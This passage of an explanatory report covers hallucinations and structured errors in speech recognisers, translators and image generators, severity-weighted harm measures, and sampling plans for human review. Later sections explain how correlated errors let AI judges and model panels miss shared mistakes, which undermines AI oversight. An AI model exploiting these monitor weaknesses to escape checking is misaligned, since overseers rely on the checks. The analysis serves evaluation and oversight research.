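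The loops soon lost the original subject and ended in familiar scenes such as city skylines, grand buildings and pastoral landscapes, according to Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026). The researchers counted 12 dominant motifs. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* reports the same result with four other generators and four other describers, with longer prompts and with more randomness. In runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures sometimes jumped to a different motif after hundreds of rounds, but the new one was just as generic. Hintze attributes most of this to the training images, whose common denominator is "what we take pictures of".

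If both models had learned perfectly from the same pairs of pictures and captions, alternating between them would in theory produce each kind of scene about as often as it appears in the training data. Twelve motifs cover far less than any large collection of photographs does, so the loop apparently exaggerates what is common. Dramatic scenes would then survive only if they were common too. This result is probably the best evidence against a built-in pull toward drama, at least in images, because small biases had 100 rounds to add up.

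However, a "bland" image can still be dramatic. The paper's abstract, which the forum user bikenaga reposted, gives stormy lighthouses as an example of a motif. A lighthouse in a storm is a cliché but also fairly dramatic, so a rater scoring pictures for danger would mark it higher than one scoring them for originality.

Loops also differ from ordinary errors because the model never receives the original again. A single caption of a clear photo depends much more on the photo. The loops show the direction in which these systems drift once the input has lost its influence, as happens when Whisper produces sign-offs for silent audio.

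The hallucinations counted in earlier sections are also mostly undramatic. Whisper's most common inventions on noise are polite thanks, 62% of the hallucinated transcripts in the AphasiaBank interviews fell into none of the harm categories, and captioning models invent ordinary objects such as dining tables. These counts have no baseline either, so they don't show whether dramatic errors are more frequent than they should be.

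### Dramatic sources, selective reporting and chosen categories

Much of the material that models learn from is dramatic. Fiction relies on conflict, subtitles come partly from thrillers, scripture is full of war and prophecy, and news focuses on trouble. The baseline can be high. Of the articles Xia and colleagues collected, 78% expressed some fear and 60% some anger. If a model invented sentences for articles like these and half of the sentences were angry, anger would be less common in the invented sentences than in the articles.

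This explanation covers the religious translations of 2018, if the head of Google Translate was right about the training data. It also covers the abusive sentences from Meta's translation models, some of which exactly matched sentences in the training data. It could cover ChatGPT's tendency toward negative details. It is plausible for Whisper's violent additions but untested, because OpenAI has not released the transcripts. It doesn't explain why browsers make news calmer, which must have another cause, such as the request for a summary or the fact that chatbots are trained to be pleasant.

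People also notice and share shocking errors more than dull ones. If a fraction d of errors is dramatic, and people are r times as likely to report a dramatic error as a dull one, then the dramatic share of reported errors is

rd / (rd + 1 − d)

Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of errors are dramatic and that people are 50 times as likely to report a dramatic error as any other. Dramatic errors would then make up 1 / 1.98, or about half, of a collection of anecdotes.

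Selective reporting could explain much of the attention that Google Translate's prophecies received, and the examples of hateful or violent translations that researchers picked out while reading the output of newer models. It can't explain the 38% harm share in the AphasiaBank study, because the researchers categorised every hallucination they had confirmed. But their search method may still have favoured dramatic content, since it was more likely to catch invented stories than stock phrases.

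The choice of categories matters more for that study. A harm share says how many errors fit the labels, and broad labels fit a good deal of ordinary speech. Suppose three labels each apply to 15% of ordinary sentences, independently of one another. Together they would apply to

1 − 0.85³ = 39%

of ordinary sentences. In the AphasiaBank study only about half of the harmful transcripts fell into the violence group, and even that label is broad, so most of the harm share is probably not about drama at all.

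Acerbi and Stubbersfield registered their hypotheses in advance, which guards against choosing hypotheses to fit the results, but they tested only kinds of content that people were already known to favour. An experiment on other content, such as practical instructions or cheerful endings, might have found effects of the same size. If so, the models' bias would not be specific to threats.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

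A speech recogniser with public training data would be a good subject because researchers could measure all three shares. They would run it on many hours of recorded speech with reliable human transcripts and collect every passage it invented, including those that repeat across runs.

Researchers would need to compare each invented passage with two others of similar length. The same model would write the first by continuing the same preceding words without any audio. To teach the model to do this, they could withhold the audio from a small part of the training examples. This would work better than giving the model silence, which the training data seems to pair with sign-offs. The second passage would come from the training transcripts, after words similar to those that preceded the error.

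Raters who don't know where a passage came from would then score each one for violence, threat and sensation, and also for dullness, politeness and cheerfulness. Meanwhile, a separate group of ordinary users would read the faulty transcripts and report whatever errors they thought worth mentioning. The competing explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The training text is dramatic | All three shares are high and about equal |
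| The model exaggerates drama in its training text | Text written without audio is more dramatic than training text |
| Weak or misleading audio adds drama | Errors are more dramatic than text written without audio |
| People report shocking errors | Reported errors are more dramatic than the full set |
| The harm categories are too broad | They fit ordinary training text about as often as errors |

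More than one of these could be true, and the size of each difference would show how much it contributes.

Matching contexts is hard, so the researchers should also change the training data. They could replace the dramatic transcripts and their audio with calm ones on the same subjects, then train a second recogniser. If drama in the errors fell by the same proportion as drama in the training text, the training data would explain it. If invented violent content still appeared at nearly the old rate, there would have to be another cause.

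The experiment would need about 900 passages in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, at the usual 5% significance level, if 15% of passages were dramatic in one group and 20% in the other. The AphasiaBank study found 312 hallucinated transcripts in nearly 40 hours of speech, many of them from the same recordings, and current recognisers would probably produce fewer per hour.

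## Why an error rate alone does not measure harm

An unremarkable error can do serious harm. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a speech recogniser that turns "there is some extra bleeding" into "there isn't some extra bleeding". One word in five is wrong, so the word error rate is 20%. Replacing "extra" with "more" would give the same rate, but the change wouldn't matter to a doctor.

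### Expected harm

A measure of harm has to include how bad each error is and whether anyone catches it. Suppose errors come in several types. For type k, let pₖ be the probability that an output contains such an error, wₖ its severity weight, and uₖ the chance that the error goes unnoticed and someone acts on it. The expected harm per output is

H = Σₖ pₖ × wₖ × uₖ

If r is the overall error rate and sₖ is the share of errors that belong to type k, then pₖ = r × sₖ, and

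H = r × Σₖ sₖ × wₖ × uₖ

The sum on the right is the average harm done by one error. Comparing two systems by r alone works only if this average is the same for both. Barring coincidence, that requires the same mix of errors, the same severity and the same chance of detection. The mix would be nearly the same if errors were purely random, but the mix of structured errors depends on each system's training data.

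Take two systems that each make 120 errors in 10,000 outputs. In the first, 38% of the errors are harmful, which is the share in the AphasiaBank interviews. In the second, 1% are. Give a harmful error a weight of 100 and a harmless one a weight of 1, and assume for now that nobody catches any of them:

- First system: 45.6 × 100 + 74.4 × 1 ≈ 4,634
- Second system: 1.2 × 100 + 118.8 × 1 ≈ 239

The first system does about nineteen times as much harm at the same error rate. But the weights are invented, and the size of the gap depends heavily on them:

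| Weight of a harmful error | First system | Second system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 302 | 125 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 530 | 131 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 4,634 | 239 | 19.4 |
| 1,000 | 45,674 | 1,319 | 34.6 |

The ratio can never exceed 38, which is the ratio between the two harm shares. A uniform weight of 100 is surely too high for the AphasiaBank errors, because the harmful categories include stray phrases thanking viewers.

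Readers who catch errors can shrink the gap between the two systems as much as the weights can. Suppose the first system's harmful errors are so obvious that readers catch 95% of them, while readers of the second system's output catch none. At a weight of 100, the totals become 302 and 239, which are fairly close.

Rare, serious errors matter even when the average severity is low. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 hospital visits, found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. The same would be true of the second system in the example, but half of its total harm comes from the one error in a hundred that is harmful.

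### Errors that readers can repair

Koenecke and colleagues contrast two errors that could have similar word error rates. A reader who sees "orchestra violence" in a transcript will probably realise that the speaker said "orchestra violins", because the wrong word doesn't fit the sentence and sounds like the right one. An invented sentence offers no such clues. It is grammatical, often suits the topic, and doesn't replace a similar-sounding phrase. It may also give the reader a false impression of the speaker.

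These errors are also hard to detect automatically. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people mark the invented words in transcripts that seven speech recognisers produced from recordings of company earnings calls. They then tested simple detection methods, including perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. Perplexity should expose gibberish, but its AUC was at most 0.62. (AUC is the chance that a random hallucinated transcript gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The best detector used the recogniser's internal state and reached an F1 score of 56.1%. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about 41%, even though they could compare each transcript with the correct one.

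Word error rate didn't separate the two groups either. Hallucinations appeared in transcripts with a rate as low as 6.25%, or one error for every sixteen words spoken.

Even trained people miss many errors in translations. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators marked the errors in machine translations of news, with the source text beside them. When they reviewed their own work, they added 30% more errors for Chinese to English and 41% more for English to German. When a second translator reviewed it instead, the additions were 59% and 55%. Some of the additions are matters of taste, and the second translators also deleted a fifth to a quarter of the original marks. But someone who relies on a translation usually can't read the source, so they probably miss more errors than these translators, who were looking for them and could read both languages.

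Sometimes nobody reads the output. Koenecke and colleagues describe hiring systems that transcribe video interviews and score the applicants automatically. A violent remark invented by the transcription software could count against an applicant before anyone saw it, and uₖ would be close to 1.

### What an average hides

A low error rate across a whole population can hide a much higher rate in one group. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Omni hallucinated on 0.013% of Mandarin recordings but on 1.778% of recordings in which speakers switch between languages. If 1% of a million recordings were of the second kind, about 307 of the million would contain hallucinations, an overall rate of 0.03%, and 178 of those 307 would be recordings with language switching. An average can also hide the gap, measured per word spoken, between speakers with and without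 aphasia.

Recording conditions can matter even more. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) tested two models on European Parliament speeches, where they rarely hallucinated, and on noisy phone calls, where the rate reached 20%. A buyer choosing a system for a call centre would badly underestimate its hallucination rate from the first result alone.

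Switching to another translation system may not help people whose documents are translated badly. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) found that translation systems came close to human quality on some documents but fell far short on others, and that all the systems did poorly on much the same documents.

### When the same error repeats

Random errors partly cancel in a total, but errors in the same direction add up. Suppose software misreads 120 bills by £10 each. If each reading is equally likely to be too high or too low, the total will typically be off by about £110 (£10 × √120). If every reading is too high, the total will be off by £1,200.

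Most cases lie in between. For n errors of typical size σ that average zero, with correlation ρ between any two of them, the typical error in the total is

σ × √(n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

With ρ = 0.1, the error in the accounts rises from £110 to £393, even though the correlation is too weak to notice in any pair of bills. Correlation between errors is also why the biased annotators in the simulated drug-safety study did more damage than the random one.

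Errors can cancel out only in totals and averages. If transcription errors lead to one patient getting too much of a drug and another too little, neither patient is better off for the other's error. For separate decisions like these, repeated and scattered errors do the same expected harm if they are equally frequent and severe. But repeated errors occur together, so a hospital might have no trouble for a year and then find the same false phrase in hundreds of records.

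### Severity weights in translation

Translation researchers already weight errors by severity. In their main framework, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error and give it a category and a severity. The version that Freitag and colleagues proposed gives 5 penalty points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. A segment too garbled to analyse gets 25 points, the maximum for any segment.

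Scoring with MQM changed the results of a leading translation contest. The contest's own raters had ranked one English-to-German translation, a deliberately free paraphrase by human linguists, last of ten. Under MQM, it ranked third, behind two other human translations and ahead of every machine translation. For Chinese to English, the two rankings were negatively correlated.

The weights do not measure harm, though. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and the ability to tell systems apart. The MQM standard recommends 10. A translation with one major error scores better than one with six minor errors at a weight of 5, but worse at a weight of 10.

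They also dropped the "critical" level that many MQM schemes include, arguing that what counts as critical depends on context and would be highly subjective. That is reasonable for general news, but it removes the distinction that matters most for harm. A fluent insult in place of a medical instruction might count as one major mistranslation and receive a 5-point penalty, while harmless gibberish receives 25.

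Experts agree with each other only moderately. In Freitag and colleagues' study, raters' average scores were within about 20% of the mean for English to German and 30% for Chinese to English. In Riley and colleagues' study, two translators working independently agreed on which of two translations was better, or that the two were equally good, 53–58% of the time. After a second pass over both sets of marks, agreement rose to 57–66%. Comparing translations side by side also makes the marks more consistent, according to *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025).

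Automatic scores are cheaper, but they are least reliable for some of the languages with little data, where bad translations are most common. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) compared several of these scores on the same translations. Scores from GPT-4.1 and from xComet, a specialised scoring model, correlated at 0.45 for English to Bengali but at −0.01 for English to Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal. The two therefore cannot both be good measures of translation quality for Bhojpuri.

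*No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022), the paper on Meta's NLLB model, describes toxic and catastrophic translations as infrequent but with an "out-sized adverse impact" on users. It counts toxic words separately from the usual quality scores. This approach is simpler because it needs no weights, and it catches errors that BLEU can miss, as when planted mismatches left ordinary test scores unchanged.

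### Clinical meaning in speech recognition

Ellis and colleagues asked two clinicians to judge transcription errors by their consequences. The clinicians compared the correct words with the transcript for 298 patient utterances from follow-up calls after cataract surgery and mock consultations with a general practitioner. For each utterance, they said whether relying on the transcript would have left their understanding of the patient's condition unchanged, changed it with minimal clinical impact, or changed it with significant clinical impact.

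Word error rate tracked these labels poorly. Scores based on shared phrases did worst, and scores that compare meaning did best, though they still tracked the labels weakly. This is partly because the researchers left out all perfect transcripts and added some with many errors, so the average word error rate was 51%. Including perfect transcripts, which have no wrong words and cause no misunderstanding, would have made word error rate track the labels better.

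The clinicians gave the same label 79% of the time, with a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements were about whether an error had no impact or a minimal one. The clinicians then resolved these differences to produce the final labels.

To automate the judgement, the researchers tuned a prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a heavy penalty for calling a significant error harmless. On 50 held-out cases, the model matched the final labels 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82 (95% interval 0.65 to 0.93). One clinician's original labels matched the final labels 94% of the time and the other's 80%. The model's result is impressive, but it shows only that the model can match two particular clinicians on cases from the same source. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the automated cataract calls.

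Other measures capture only part of the clinical meaning. Some researchers count errors only in medical terms, but *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025) points out that this counts "ampicillin" written for "amoxicillin" as one ordinary substitution, although the two antibiotics have different uses. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a transcript keeps the speaker's meaning. The model's judgments were close to those of 25 lay people and five experts on 120 utterances, but a yes-or-no judgment does not distinguish an error about a meal from an error about a dose.

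Language models may also be poor at the judgements that most need an expert. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), three models rated the risk in 1,200 answers to patients. Their agreement on severity, where 1 is perfect, was 0.71 for how the answers expressed doses, about 0.31 for overconfident claims, and 0.19 for high-alert medication. Even where agreement was higher, all three models could be wrong in the same way.

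### Counting hallucinations separately

Another option is to report how often a recogniser invents text, next to its word error rate. Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, did this for about 20 models, using GPT-4o mini to label the errors. Models with almost the same word error rate differed widely:

| Model and test | Word error rate | Recordings with a hallucination |
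|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, conversational speech | 21.3% | 2.4% |
| Whisper small (English), the same speech | 20.8% | 10.7% |
| wav2vec2, earnings calls | 19.6% | 1.0% |
| Whisper large-v3, medical consultations | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| Whisper large-v3, Supreme Court hearings | 18.8% | 15.4% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same audio. HuBERT has no language-model decoder that could continue a sentence on its own, so presumably more of its errors are misspellings and mishearings that a reader could correct. Some of the variation between tests may come from recording length, since a longer recording is more likely to contain invented text.

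GPT-4o mini's labels matched a human annotator's 60% of the time, while two human annotators agreed with each other 71% of the time. These checks used mostly very bad transcripts, so they provide little evidence about subtle inventions.

A count of hallucinations does not measure their severity. On the earnings calls in HALAS, the speech recognisers Parakeet and Canary hallucinated at nearly identical rates, 33.7% and 33.6%. Ordinary rates would be much lower, because the researchers chose recordings on which the seven recognisers disagreed. But severe hallucinations, which contradict or change the meaning, made up over 38% of Canary's hallucinations and only somewhat over 25% of Parakeet's, so nearly equal error rates came with unequal harm. GPT-4o mini assigned the severity levels, and the high agreement that Barański and colleagues report is among its own five attempts at each case, not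 with a person.

*Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models* (Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) scores each transcript on four scales, for invented words, sound, grammar and meaning. Its examples show that word error rate doesn't measure how much an error changes the meaning. Dropping "not" from "I can not rotate my neck" gives a word error rate of about 16%, while writing "light headed" for "lightheaded" gives 67%. The meaning scale correctly rates the first error as worse, with 61 points out of 100 compared with 9 for the second.

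Distance in meaning doesn't measure harm either. Writing "335 cc" for "35 cc" scores 42 for distance, while a transcript with "bag" for "back" and "stand" for "extend" scores 60. A nurse would probably guess what the second one meant, but could mistake the wrong volume for a correct one.

*MISHAP-Bench* (2026) measures hallucination in models that answer questions about sound. It has 12,000 questions and uses a judge to check whether the audio supports each answer. Gemini 3.7 Flash hallucinated on 36.5% of the questions. All ten models did worst on music and best on speech, so the overall rate depends on the mix of recordings.

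Studies of language models in medicine still rarely measure harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist, cites a review of 30 studies of language models that summarise medical text. Reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%, but only one study analysed the risk to patients.

### The case for plain error rates

Error rates have advantages. Once a correct transcript exists, a program can calculate the word error rate of any number of systems at almost no cost, and two laboratories will get the same answer if they clean up the text in the same way. MQM, by contrast, needs professional translators. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a reliable ranking takes about 950 rated segments per system for English to German and 3,700 for Chinese to English.

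Higher error rates do often come with more serious errors. In the data from Atwany and colleagues, ranking 13 test sets by Whisper large-v3's word error rate gives nearly the same order as ranking them by its hallucination rate, with a rank correlation of about 0.93. Both rates fall as Whisper models get larger, although the gains level off. In the MQM study, counting only major errors gave almost the same ranking of systems as the full score. For English to German, so did counting only minor errors, which suggests that systems that make fewer small mistakes usually make fewer large ones.

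Severity weights are open to dispute and manipulation. A company that sets its own weights can choose ones that favour its product. Koudounas and colleagues concede that no set of weights suits every use, and they decline to merge their four scales into one score.

These are good reasons to keep reporting error rates, but the rates are less helpful for choosing between two similar systems. The correlation across 13 very different test sets mostly reflects how difficult each set is, since court hearings, for example, are harder than audiobooks. HuBERT and the small Whisper model differ by only half a point in word error rate but by a factor of four in hallucinations. Optimising an error rate can also weaken its link to harm, as happened when training for a caption score made some models invent more objects.

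Structure can also reduce harm, because people can look for errors they expect. In HALAS, a recogniser's ten most common invented phrases made up 55% of its marked hallucinations on average, and thirteen phrases appeared on the lists of all seven recognisers. People already use phrase lists to find the sign-offs that Whisper invents, which would be impossible if the errors were different every time.

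However, the most predictable errors are often the least harmful. Words and phrases commonly invented on the earnings calls include "you", "okay" and "thank you", which do little damage and are too common in real speech to delete safely. In the worked example, harmless errors account for 62% of the first system's error rate but less than 2% of its expected harm.

People who can't agree on a weight can still work out where it would change their decision. Suppose the second system made 480 errors in 10,000 outputs, four times as many as the first, with 1% of them harmful as before. If w is the weight of a harmful error, the two systems do equal harm when

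45.6w + 74.4 = 4.8w + 475.2

which gives w ≈ 9.8. Anyone who thinks that a harmful error is at least ten times as bad as a harmless one should prefer the system with four times the error rate, provided that readers are equally likely to miss the errors of both.

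## Choosing which outputs people should check

A severity weight is of little use without an estimate of how often harmful errors occur, and getting that estimate usually requires people to read some of the output. Reading is slow, so it matters which outputs they read.

### Simple random checks

The simplest plan is to draw outputs at random and count the harmful ones. In the AphasiaBank interviews, about 0.45% of transcripts contained a harmful invention (38% of the 1.2% that contained any invention). If each output is harmful with probability p, then n independent checks all come back clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful output, that probability has to fall to 5%:

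n = log 0.05 / log(1 − 0.0045) ≈ 664

So a checker has to read about 660 transcripts to be fairly sure of seeing one. Someone who reads only 100 has a 64% chance of finding none.

The same equation gives the rule of three. If n checks find no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. A hospital that reads 300 notes and finds nothing wrong can rule out failure rates above about 1%. If it produces 100,000 notes a year, up to about 1,000 of them could still be bad.

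Estimating the rate of harmful outputs takes more checks than ruling out a high rate. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimated rate and the true one, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of outputs checked. If the rate is 0.45%, people who check 1,000 outputs will find 4.5 harmful ones on average, with a standard error of 0.21 percentage points, nearly half the rate. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 points would take about 18,000 checks.

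### Reading more of the risky outputs

Structured errors are more common in some groups of outputs than in others, so checkers can do better than picking outputs at random, which no plan could do if errors were random. In stratified sampling, checkers divide the outputs into groups, sample each group at a chosen rate, and reweight the results.

Suppose a tenth of a system's outputs come from conditions that often cause errors, such as noisy recordings or a language with little training data. If 3.6% of those outputs are harmful, compared with 0.1% of the rest, the overall rate is again 0.45%. The checkers can read 1,000 of 100,000 outputs, and they read 500 from each group.

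They will find about 18 harmful outputs in the risky group and 0.5 in the rest. Dividing 18.5 by 1,000 gives 1.85%, about four times the true rate, because risky outputs make up half the sample but only a tenth of the total. To correct this, the checkers divide each group's count by its inclusion probability, the chance that an output in that group was sampled. They read 500 of the 10,000 risky outputs, or one in 20, so each harmful output they find there counts as 20. Each one they find in the rest counts as 180. The estimated total is 18 × 20 + 0.5 × 180 = 450 harmful outputs in 100,000, or 0.45%. *Active Testing* (2021) shows the need for this correction in tests on an image classifier, where uncorrected estimates from targeted samples clearly overstated the model's error.

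If group h makes up a share Wₕ of all outputs, has a harmful rate pₕ and gets nₕ checks, the standard error of the reweighted estimate is

√( Σₕ Wₕ² × pₕ(1 − pₕ) / nₕ )

For a fixed number of checks, this is smallest when each nₕ is proportional to Wₕ × √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)). In the invented case, that means giving the risky tenth about 40% of the checks:

| Checks in the risky group | Checks in the rest | Harmful outputs found, on average | Standard error, in points |
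|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever a random draw gives | | 4.5 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 900 | 4.5 | 0.21 |
| 396 | 604 | 14.9 | 0.15 |
| 500 | 500 | 18.5 | 0.15 |
| 900 | 100 | 32.5 | 0.29 |

Checking 900 outputs from the risky group and 100 from the rest finds seven times as many harmful outputs as a random draw, but it estimates the rate less accurately. The 100 checks usually find nothing harmful, and the estimate is then about 0.36%. About one time in ten, they find a harmful output, which stands for 900 others and raises the estimate to about 1.26%.

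The best sample therefore depends on its purpose. A developer looking for errors to fix should read almost only risky outputs, while a buyer who wants to know the error rate should spread the checks more evenly across all outputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction: "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability".

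Nobody knows the group rates beforehand, and a bad guess can make the estimate less precise than one from a random draw. If the supposedly risky group were no riskier than the rest, the standard error would be 0.27 points with the even split and 0.60 with the 900–100 split, compared with 0.21 with a random draw.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested ways to choose which outputs people check, using datasets that were already fully labelled by humans. They grouped outputs by an automatic judge's score and recommend starting with the cautious plan of checking each group in proportion to its size. Unequal plans did better on some datasets but worse where the judge gave confident scores but human opinions varied. Setting the plan from a small pilot sample, with some restraint, reduced the error for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but in only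 one of eight tests on human preferences.

Their advice fits common outcomes, such as which of two answers people prefer. When failures are rare, proportional sampling hardly improves on a random draw, as the second row of the table shows. An even split is probably a better starting point if there is good reason to think one group is riskier.

### Errors that arrive together

The calculations so far treat outputs as independent, but structured errors often come in clusters, for example from one speaker or one faulty microphone. If a sample has m outputs from each cluster, and errors within a cluster have correlation ρ, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by the factor

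1 + (m − 1)ρ

With a correlation of 0.05, reading 20 segments from each of 50 recordings gives a factor of 1.95, so the 1,000 checks are equivalent to about 513 independent ones. Reading two segments from each of 500 recordings instead gives a factor of 1.05, and the checks are equivalent to about 952. Clustering also weakens the evidence when checkers find no failures. With a factor of 1.95, 300 checks without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 2%, rather than 1%.

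Running a system twice on the same input also creates clusters. The AphasiaBank totals imply a correlation of about 0.8 between the two runs of a segment, which gives a factor of 1.8. The study's roughly 26,280 transcripts therefore provide about as much information on Whisper's hallucination rate as 14,600 transcripts of different segments. Even that figure is too high, because many segments came from the same speakers.

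### Comparing a model with itself

Checkers can also look for outputs that differ between two attempts. Koenecke and colleagues found Whisper's hallucinations this way, but the method misses any that come out identically both times. Such repeats can be common. Spracklen and colleagues found that 43% of the false package names they retested came back in all ten runs.

Tan and colleagues measured how much this matters for answers to trivia and science questions. One detector they tested, semantic entropy, samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely the answers spread. For errors that varied between samples, its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the model and the questions. For errors that were the same in all fifteen samples, its AUC was between 0.36 and 0.54, which is about as good as guessing or worse.

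That failure is partly a result of how the researchers selected those errors, which they chose for their lack of spread. But a detector trained on the model's internal state also did worse on them. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the detector's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

In the same study, larger models made far fewer errors that varied from run to run, but as many or slightly more errors that repeated. Comparing runs may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

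### Comparing different models

A different model may not repeat the error. When Tan and colleagues also gave their detector the internal state of another model reading the same answer, the AUC for detecting Llama's repeated errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses a signal that takes less computation: how improbable the first model's answer is under another model. This signal flagged errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did on tests of general knowledge, trivia and mathematics.

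In speech recognition, comparing Whisper with any of its five rivals would probably have exposed the inventions in all 187 AphasiaBank segments.

But language models share many errors. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and examined which pairs agreed most. On the leaderboard with 71 models, agreement was only about 2 points higher when the models had the same developer, but about 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the leaderboard with 349 models, a shared developer and a shared architecture each added about 7 points, and the same difference in accuracy added 5. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

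Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same tendency with a measure that removes the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and evenly spread, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 / 3 = 81.3% of the questions. If they actually agree on 87%, their similarity is (87 − 81.3) / (100 − 81.3) = 0.30. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give each option, not just their final answers.

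Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy. The researchers did not establish why. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

Shared errors also distort the results when one model grades another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. A large Qwen model accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). The judges' scores correlated with their similarity to the model they were grading at 0.84 on average, and at 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge, after controlling for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they accept wrong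 answers that they would have given too.

### How many opinions a panel is worth

Adding more models helps less than one might expect. The clustering correction also applies to a panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, which is worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges:

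9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Wrongly reporting a contradiction accounted for 51% of the errors on those items, although "contradiction" was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items.

Choosing model judges from different companies may not make their errors much more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.88 independent judges. Adding five weaker open-weight models raised that to 3.83, though a more independent panel did not always have the most accurate majority vote.

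*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) likewise reports that a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Anyone choosing a model as a checker should therefore measure how often its errors overlap with those of the model it checks, rather than assume that a model from a different developer will make different errors.

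*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) argues that disagreement between models is strong evidence that something needs checking, while agreement is only weak evidence that an answer is right. One of its own wrong translations was caught only because a cheaper model disagreed with the first model.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence of correctness on some tasks than on others. In the test of Colombian law by Manrique and colleagues, all 15 models were right on 95 of the 305 questions and all were wrong on five, so an answer that all 15 shared was right at least 95% of the time. In the study of nine judges, all were right on 290 items and all were wrong on 51, so up to 15% of their unanimous verdicts could have been wrong.

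Relying on unanimity also leaves people many questions to check, because the models disagreed on the other 205 legal questions, two thirds of the total. A majority vote would settle these without human review, but its overall accuracy was 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a person who could recognise the correct answer would nearly always find it among the models' answers. Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's poor accuracy to correlated errors. The weaker models, one of which was right only 57.7% of the time, must also have contributed.

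### Fallback translators

Sometimes a checking model can replace the bad output as well as flag it. Guerreiro and colleagues tried this with translation, passing the sentence to a fallback model whenever the first model hallucinated.

The M2M models, which share training data, were poor fallbacks for each other's unrelated translations, and the largest was especially poor at correcting those of its student, SMaLL100. When SMaLL100 was the fallback instead, it corrected unrelated translations more often than repetitive ones, perhaps because its design and training differ from those of the other models.

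Fallbacks from outside the family worked much better. The researchers tried OpenAI's GPT models and NLLB, and both improved the translations substantially, most of all for languages with little training data. Repetitive outputs almost disappeared. NLLB is also a Meta model but has different training data, which again suggests that a model's data and training matter more than the company behind it. (The GPT models may have seen the test sentences during training, so their results could be too good.)

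A fallback helps only when something triggers it. The researchers detected unrelated translations with a method that needs access to the translator's internals. Users of a commercial service don't have that access, so they would need another detector, and any unrelated translations it missed would reach readers unchanged.

### Probe inputs and a random reserve

Testers can also create inputs for which they already know the right output. A silent recording should produce a blank transcript, a translation of gibberish should not contain a prophecy, and a model counting the legs of a dog in a photo edited to add one should answer five. Since no expert has to work out the answers, a developer can run thousands of these tests after every update.

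Guerreiro and colleagues probed translation models in this way, using misspellings and inserted words. People then checked a sample of the outputs that the test had automatically flagged as hallucinations, and over 85% did contain material unrelated to the source.

The researchers also tested a more realistic disturbance by having Whisper transcribe spoken versions of the sentences and giving the transcripts to the translator. For Asturian, the largest M2M model and SMaLL100 hallucinated on altered sentences significantly more often than the smallest M2M model. Developers can't assume that a result for one language or model size holds for others.

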